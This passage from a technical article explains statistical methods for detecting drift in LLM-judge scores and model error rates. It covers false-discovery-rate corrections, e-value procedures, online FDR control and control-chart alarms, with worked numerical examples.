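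The alarm is slow partly because the method tests the average error since monitoring began. GLIDE, which implements the method, warns that a long stable history delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 0.30 for a year and then jumps to 0.45, with an alarm threshold of 0.35. Even if the error rates were known exactly, the running average would take another 26 weeks to reach 0.35. GLIDE suggests averaging only the most recent batches.

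Some methods use no live labels. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's errors and track the share of rows with a high predicted error. The predictions can be poor as long as they roughly separate large errors from small ones. On artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, it detected 48%, and 2% of its alarms were false.

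The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of rows the second model wrongly flags does not rise above its level in the original data. A team cannot check this without labels. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments, where the second model stayed fixed. If a language-model judge did the flagging and became harsher, it would flag more good responses and break the assumption. The monitor would then report a failing system when only the judge had changed.

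## Controlling false discoveries across many drift tests

When there is no drift, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, and most monitoring teams run many tests. Suppose a team scores responses on five rubrics for eight user groups and tests every combination each week, which makes 40 tests a week and 2,080 a year. With no drift, the team should still expect two false alarms a week, or 104 a year. If it ran each test separately on each tenth of the score range, as Landesberg and Narayan suggest for residuals, it should expect ten times as many false alarms.

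The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. For 40 independent tests at the 5% level, it is 87% when nothing has drifted. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, with the share counted as zero when there are no alarms. If nothing has drifted, every alarm is false, so the two rates are equal. They differ when some combinations have drifted. If ten combinations have drifted and the tests flag all ten plus one stable combination, that week counts as an error in the family-wise rate, but only one of its eleven alarms is false.

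Which error rate to control depends on what happens after an alarm. An engineer reviewing a list of suspicious rubrics can tolerate one wrong entry in ten. If any alarm triggers a rollback, the team should limit the chance of even one false alarm.

### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

The *Bonferroni correction* controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For four configurations, Landesberg and Narayan use a limit of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Li applies the same correction to betting wealth. With ten anchor processes and a 10% error rate, the wealth limit is 10/0.1 = 100.

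The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the false discovery rate at a level α. For K tests it has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest p-value the limit kα/K.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that test and every test with a smaller p-value.

The *Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure* follows the same steps but first divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. For ten tests, that sum is 2.93. The table shows all three corrections at level 0.1.

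| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.065 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0273 |
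| 9 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0307 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0341 |

Benjamini–Hochberg flags five tests, Bonferroni two and Benjamini–Yekutieli one. For Benjamini–Hochberg, a cutoff of 0.041 would give at most 0.41 false alarms on average across ten tests without drift. Five tests have p-values at or below that cutoff, so the estimated share of false alarms is 0.41/5, or 8%. Raising the cutoff to 0.065 would add a sixth test but increase the estimate to 0.65/6, or 11%, which is over the limit.

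Benjamini–Yekutieli can be stricter than Bonferroni because its limit for the smallest p-value is Bonferroni's limit divided by 2.93. Its limits increase with rank and exceed Bonferroni's from rank three, but the p-values may already be above them by then. Here the third p-value, 0.012, is slightly above its limit. If it had been 0.0102, Benjamini–Yekutieli would have flagged three tests and Bonferroni still only two. Both corrections work under any dependence between tests, and Bonferroni's guarantee is stronger, so Benjamini–Yekutieli is worth using only if a team expects many real drifts at once. The team has to choose between them before it sees the p-values.

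With Benjamini–Hochberg, the result for one test also depends on which others the team includes. Adding ten tests on irrelevant user groups, all with large p-values, would halve every limit and reduce the number of flagged tests from five to three. Adding five near-copies of the rubric with the p-value of 0.001 would instead lead the procedure to flag the copies and also the test at 0.065, even though the evidence for that test has not changed. Rubrics such as "helpful", "useful" and "answers the question" could easily have this effect. A short list of distinct rubrics, fixed in advance, avoids both problems.

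### One judge behind every test

Drift tests are rarely independent, because the same judge scores every rubric, often on the same responses. A batch of unusual requests or a problem at the judge's provider can shift all the results together.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) summarises what older theory guarantees in this case. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate at or below its target α if the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Roughly, the other p-values must not tend to fall as the p-value of a test without drift rises. One-sided tests on positively correlated normal averages meet this condition. Drift tests are usually two-sided, so that example does not cover them. Under the worst possible dependence, the false discovery rate can reach α multiplied by the factor that Benjamini–Yekutieli divides by.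 For 40 tests the factor is 4.28, so a nominal 10% could become 43%. Noise from a shared judge mostly pushes results the same way, so Benjamini–Hochberg is probably safe enough for most teams.

Benjamini–Hochberg can hold the false discovery rate at its target and still raise many false alarms in a single week. Suppose the noise in the 40 tests is entirely shared, so that all of them have the same p-value. At level 0.1, the procedure then flags either all 40 tests or none. Without drift, it flags all 40 in one week out of ten on average, so the false discovery rate is exactly 10%. If the tests were independent, a false alarm would also occur in one week out of ten, but it would nearly always involve only one or two tests.

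Now suppose that ten combinations really have drifted, with tiny p-values, and the other 30 share a single p-value. In nine weeks out of ten, the list contains only the ten real drifts, but in the other one it contains all 40 combinations, and three quarters of them are false. The average false share is 7.5%. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) discusses another measure, mFDR, which divides the expected number of false discoveries by the expected number of all discoveries. In this example it is 3/13, or 23%, which is about the share of false alarms a team would find if it checked a year's alarms.

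Forty alarms in one week are not forty independent pieces of evidence. They could come from one unlucky batch or from a real change in the judge, since either would affect many rubrics at once. Rescoring the anchors on another day would usually show which it was.

### Why the p-values have to be right first

These corrections deal with dependence between tests. They cannot repair p-values that ignore dependence between rows.

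Suppose each of the 40 tests uses 200 rows a day, and two rows from the same day have the correlation of 0.02 from the earlier examples. The correct standard error is then 2.23 times the usual one. With the usual standard error, a single 5% test would give a false alarm 38% of the time. Bonferroni lowers the p-value threshold to 0.00125, but each test would still have a 15% chance of a false alarm. The team would get about six false alarms a week instead of the expected one in twenty weeks. Benjamini–Yekutieli at level 0.1 would also fail, raising at least one false alarm in more than 99% of weeks if the tests are independent of one another and nothing has drifted.

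Stricter limits inflate the false alarm rate by a larger factor, because they depend on the far tail of the distribution. The uncorrected test has about eight times its intended false alarm rate, and the Bonferroni test has about 120 times. With ten trusted labels a day, the usual standard error is only 8% too small, but the family-wise rate for 40 tests still rises from 5% to 11%.

The p-values should therefore come from daily means or a block bootstrap. One week has only seven daily means, too few to estimate their standard deviation reliably, so the team should use a longer stable period for that estimate.

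Testing for drift many times can also require smaller p-values than some methods can produce. A bootstrap with 1,000 resamples cannot give a p-value much below 0.001, but with 40 tests at level 0.1, the Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.0006. Comparing one new judge run with 19 baseline runs cannot give a p-value below 0.05. With 40 such comparisons, Benjamini–Hochberg at level 0.1 can flag drift only if at least 20 of them reach that minimum.

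### e-BH: false discovery control from betting wealth

A team that monitors with e-processes gets a betting wealth from each test instead of a p-value. Whenever the team looks, that wealth is an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. Wang and Ramdas's *e-BH* procedure adapts Benjamini–Hochberg to e-values. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk), and flags the top k.

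For Li's ten anchor processes at level 0.1, the e-BH limits for the five largest values are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20. Suppose the judge has become harsher, and the five processes that test for harshness have values of 60, 45, 35, 24 and 21. None has reached Li's Bonferroni limit of 100, so Li's monitor raises no alarm. But the fifth largest value is above its e-BH limit of 20, so e-BH flags all five rubrics.

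A short proof shows that e-BH keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged tests at or below α. If e-BH flags R of the K tests, every flagged e-value is at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times that e-value. Each false alarm adds 1/R to the share of flagged tests that are false alarms, so that share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values for all tests without drift. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most one, and there are at most K of them, so the expected share is at most α. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the e-values depend on one another, so e-BH needs no correction when the tests share a judge.

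According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, e-BH keeps this guarantee even when a team uses the data to decide when to stop its e-processes. Li could therefore replace the limit of 100 with the e-BH limits. If the judge has not changed, all ten null hypotheses are true, and the probability of ever raising an alarm is still at most 10%. If the judge shifted equally on all five rubrics, each process would need a wealth of 20 instead of 100, which takes roughly a third fewer anchors. If it shifted on only one rubric, e-BH would not reduce the number of anchors needed.

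e-BH works poorly with ordinary p-values, which must first be converted to e-values. Wang and Ramdas give the conversion e = 1/√p − 1, which turns the smallest p-value in the table, 0.001, into an e-value of 31. The next two become 10 and 8. The limits for the e-values, ranked from largest to smallest, start at 100, 50 and 33, so e-BH flags none of the ten tests. If a team knows how an e-value is distributed when there is no drift, it can multiply the e-value by a "boosting" factor before applying e-BH. This factor is often between 1.3 and 10 in Wang and Ramdas's stylised examples. They consider e-values safer when assumptions are in doubt and p-values more powerful when the assumptions hold.

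Errors in e-values also do less harm. If an e-value's expected value is 1.2 instead of 1, the bound on the false discovery rate rises from 10% to at most 12%. But the error has to be small, because e-BH would have counted the wealth of 308 from the previous section's burst of hard requests as strong evidence.

### Tests that keep arriving

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all of its p-values at once, but a monitoring team gets new ones every week. Running the procedure separately each week controls the false discovery rate for each week's list, but not for the whole year. Suppose real drift occurs in two weeks of the year and the tests catch it both times. At level 0.1, about five of the other 50 weeks will have a false alarm, so about five of the seven weeks with alarms, or 71%, will be false alarms. The weekly false discovery rate is still at most 10% because it counts the 45 weeks without alarms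 as zeros.

*Online* procedures control the rate over the whole sequence of tests. They treat the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each discovery earns some back. Javanmard and Montanari introduced one called LORD. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, describe its basic rule as keeping

(sum of all test levels so far) / (number of discoveries so far, or 1 if there are none) ≤ α.

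The sum of the test levels is an upper bound on the expected number of false alarms, so dividing it by the number of alarms estimates the share that are false. Benjamini–Hochberg uses a similar estimate, which is why *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) calls LORD++, an improved version of LORD, the online analogue of Benjamini–Hochberg.

Suppose a team runs one test a week with α = 0.1, starts with a budget of 0.05, and allocates a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of it to week t. These shares add up to one. The test level is 0.025 in the first week, 0.00045 in the tenth and 0.00002 at the end of the year. A discovery in week 10 would bring the level in week 11 back to 0.025. Without a discovery, the tests soon become too strict to detect anything, a problem called *alpha-death*. The standard schedules decline more slowly, but their levels also approach zero.

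Two later procedures allocate the error budget more carefully. SAFFRON estimates how much of it went to tests without drift. Under SAFFRON, a test whose p-value is below a set value, often 0.5, uses none of the budget because it may be a real discovery, as *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains. ADDIS also ignores tests with very large p-values, which helps when p-values without drift tend to be too high. *SAFFRON* (2018) reports that the procedure makes more discoveries than earlier methods. But Rebjock and colleagues found that SAFFRON and ADDIS improve on LORD mainly when more than half of the tests concern real effects. All three perform about equally badly when anomalies are rare, as judge drift presumably is unless a provider updates its models every week.

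Rebjock and colleagues avoid alpha-death by multiplying the weight of each past test and discovery by a constant δ, slightly below one, at every step. The test level then never falls below αη(1 − δ), where η is a smoothing constant in the measure they control. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.99 and η = 1, the minimum is 0.001. In simulated series of 20,000 values with very rare anomalies, the standard procedures found almost nothing. The versions with decaying weights still detected a substantial share of the anomalies, but more of their discoveries were false alarms. With 40 tests a week, a minimum level of 0.001 gives a false alarm about every 25 weeks for as long as the monitor runs.

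They also tested the procedures on a public dataset of server measurements in which 4% of time points were anomalous. Neither the standard nor the forgetful versions kept the ordinary false discovery rate close to its target, though they did better on the forgetful version of the rate. The p-values were probably the cause, because the forecasting model assumed normally distributed data and did not remove serial dependence. The researchers also took the smallest p-value across all the measurements at each time point without correcting for that selection.

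Online procedures have another weakness when judge drift persists, as it usually does. If the judge becomes harsher on one rubric and nobody fixes it for ten weeks, that rubric's weekly tests give ten correct discoveries. Each discovery increases the error budget and loosens the tests for every other rubric, an effect called "piggybacking". Removing the rubric from the sequence until the team recalibrates it would prevent this. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* lists online procedures for e-values as well, which might suit a team that already runs betting monitors.

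### The first alarm on a control chart

Landesberg and Narayan suggest monitoring residuals with CUSUM or EWMA charts "with FDR control across anchors", but do not explain how. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure takes p-values as input, and a control chart gives only the time of an alarm. Running a separate chart for each anchor would not control false discoveries either. With 200 anchors rescored daily and an average run length of 465 scores per chart, there would be about three false alarms a week.

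Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any monitor with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. If the average wait for a false alarm is finite, an alarm is certain to come eventually even if nothing ever changes, and every alarm is then false. In that case, a team that waits for its first alarm and then acts will act on a list that is entirely false. Raising the chart's limit so that the average wait is 10,000 observations delays the false alarm but does not prevent it.

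In the worst case, nothing in the log ever changes and every alarm is false. If a chart gives one false alarm a year and the judge changes four times a year, about one alarm in five is false. This share depends on how often providers change their models, which the team neither knows nor controls.

A method that Gandy and Lau published in 2013 keeps the false discovery rate at or below the chosen level on any date chosen in advance. It turns CUSUM values into p-values and applies Benjamini–Hochberg at every time step, which is close to what Landesberg and Narayan seem to have in mind. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested what happens if a team reports at the first alarm instead. They simulated 100 data streams over 400 time steps, with a target false discovery rate of 5%. In some runs nothing changed, and in others the mean of 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101.

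| Method | False discovery rate, no change | False discovery rate, 50 streams change | Changed streams in first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with fixed-date control | 90.6% | 62.0% | 1.2 |
| CUSUM with level divided by 400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.1 |

With fixed-date control, 91% of runs without a change raised a false alarm. When the change came at step 251, the first alarm was false in 82% of runs, a higher rate than for a change at step 101 because there was more time for a false alarm to come first. Dividing the level by the number of time steps solves the problem, but detection then took 38 to 39 observations after the change, compared with about 29 for e-d-BH, the paper's own method.

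### Error over patience

Since no chart with a finite run length can keep the false discovery rate low at every possible stopping time, Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose letting the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. Their measure, *error over patience*, is the largest possible value of

false discovery rate when the team stops / expected time until it stops.

The maximum covers every pattern of changes and every stopping rule with a finite expected duration. If the measure is at most α, a team that expects to monitor for at most B days has a false discovery rate of at most αB. To keep that rate at or below 10% over a 90-day quarter, the team would set α to 0.1/90, or about 0.0011. The average wait for the first false alarm across all its tests is then at least 1/α, or 900 days.

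The method replaces e-processes with *e-detectors*. Imagine that a new gambler arrives every day with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. An e-detector can be the total wealth of all the gamblers so far:

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × Lₜ,

where Lₜ is the factor by which day t's bet multiplies their money. Without a change, each gambler's wealth averages at most one, so the total after t days averages at most t. After a change, the gambler who has just arrived starts with a full unit, however long the quiet period before it was. *e-d-BH* applies the e-BH rule to these totals. With 40 tests and α = 0.0011, it flags r tests when the r-th largest total is at least 36,000/r.

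An ordinary e-BH monitor would need an e-value of only 400/r, but it has to divide a single unit of starting capital among all the days on which a change could begin. The paper describes one way to do this, which reserves a share 1/(j(j + 1)) for a change that begins on day j. The bet that starts on the day of the change must then grow by a factor of 400j(j + 1)/r. This factor is 36,000/r for a change on day 9 and about 1.5 million/r for a change on day 60, when the monitor would need roughly a third more data than e-d-BH. In return, it keeps the false discovery rate below 10% however long it runs. This does not contradict the theorem, because the monitor never raises an alarm in most logs without a change, so its average run length is infinite.

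The theory behind error over patience allows only one change per stream and covers only the current list of flagged tests, which limits its use on production logs. A team that recalibrates and restarts after each alarm would need a new error budget each time, and restarting every quarter with a 10% budget could produce several false lists over a few years. The bets must also be fair given everything seen in all the streams, and dependent live scores may not meet that condition.

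### Weekly reviews and live alarms

For a weekly review, fixed-date control is enough, because the team looks at the results on dates set in advance. The simplest version applies Benjamini–Hochberg each Monday to the previous week's tests, with p-values that allow for dependent rows. In a year without drift, a level of 0.1 would give about five weeks with a false alarm, and a level of 0.02 about one. The guarantee fails if someone sees a bad chart on Wednesday and brings the review forward.

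Fixed-date control also finds changes a little sooner. In another of Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, an e-value method with this guarantee took 68 observations to identify 80% of 50 changed streams, compared with 77 for e-d-BH. Separate detectors without a correction for the number of streams also took 68 observations, but they raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs without a change.

A live alarm needs a guarantee that holds no matter when it goes off. If the alarm only has to show that the judge has changed, one anchor monitor for the judge as a whole is better than 40 separate ones. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that methods that detect a change without locating it usually raise an alarm sooner, especially when many streams change together. For a single CUSUM, the team should state the average time between false alarms rather than claim control of the false discovery rate. If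 it needs a firm limit on the chance of any false alarm, it should use an e-process. If the alarm must identify which rubrics changed, e-BH and e-d-BH are the suitable choices.

After an alarm, the team can decide which rubrics drifted by rescoring all the anchors and applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the new run alone. The scores that triggered the alarm are a poor basis for this decision because the team is looking at them only for being extreme. If the chart gives one false alarm a year and the follow-up uses a level of 0.1, the team will act on a false alarm about once in ten years. This assumes that the noise in the new run is independent of the noise that set off the alarm, so the run should take place on another day. It also assumes an accurate baseline, since baseline scores that were slightly too high would make both runs show the same false drift.
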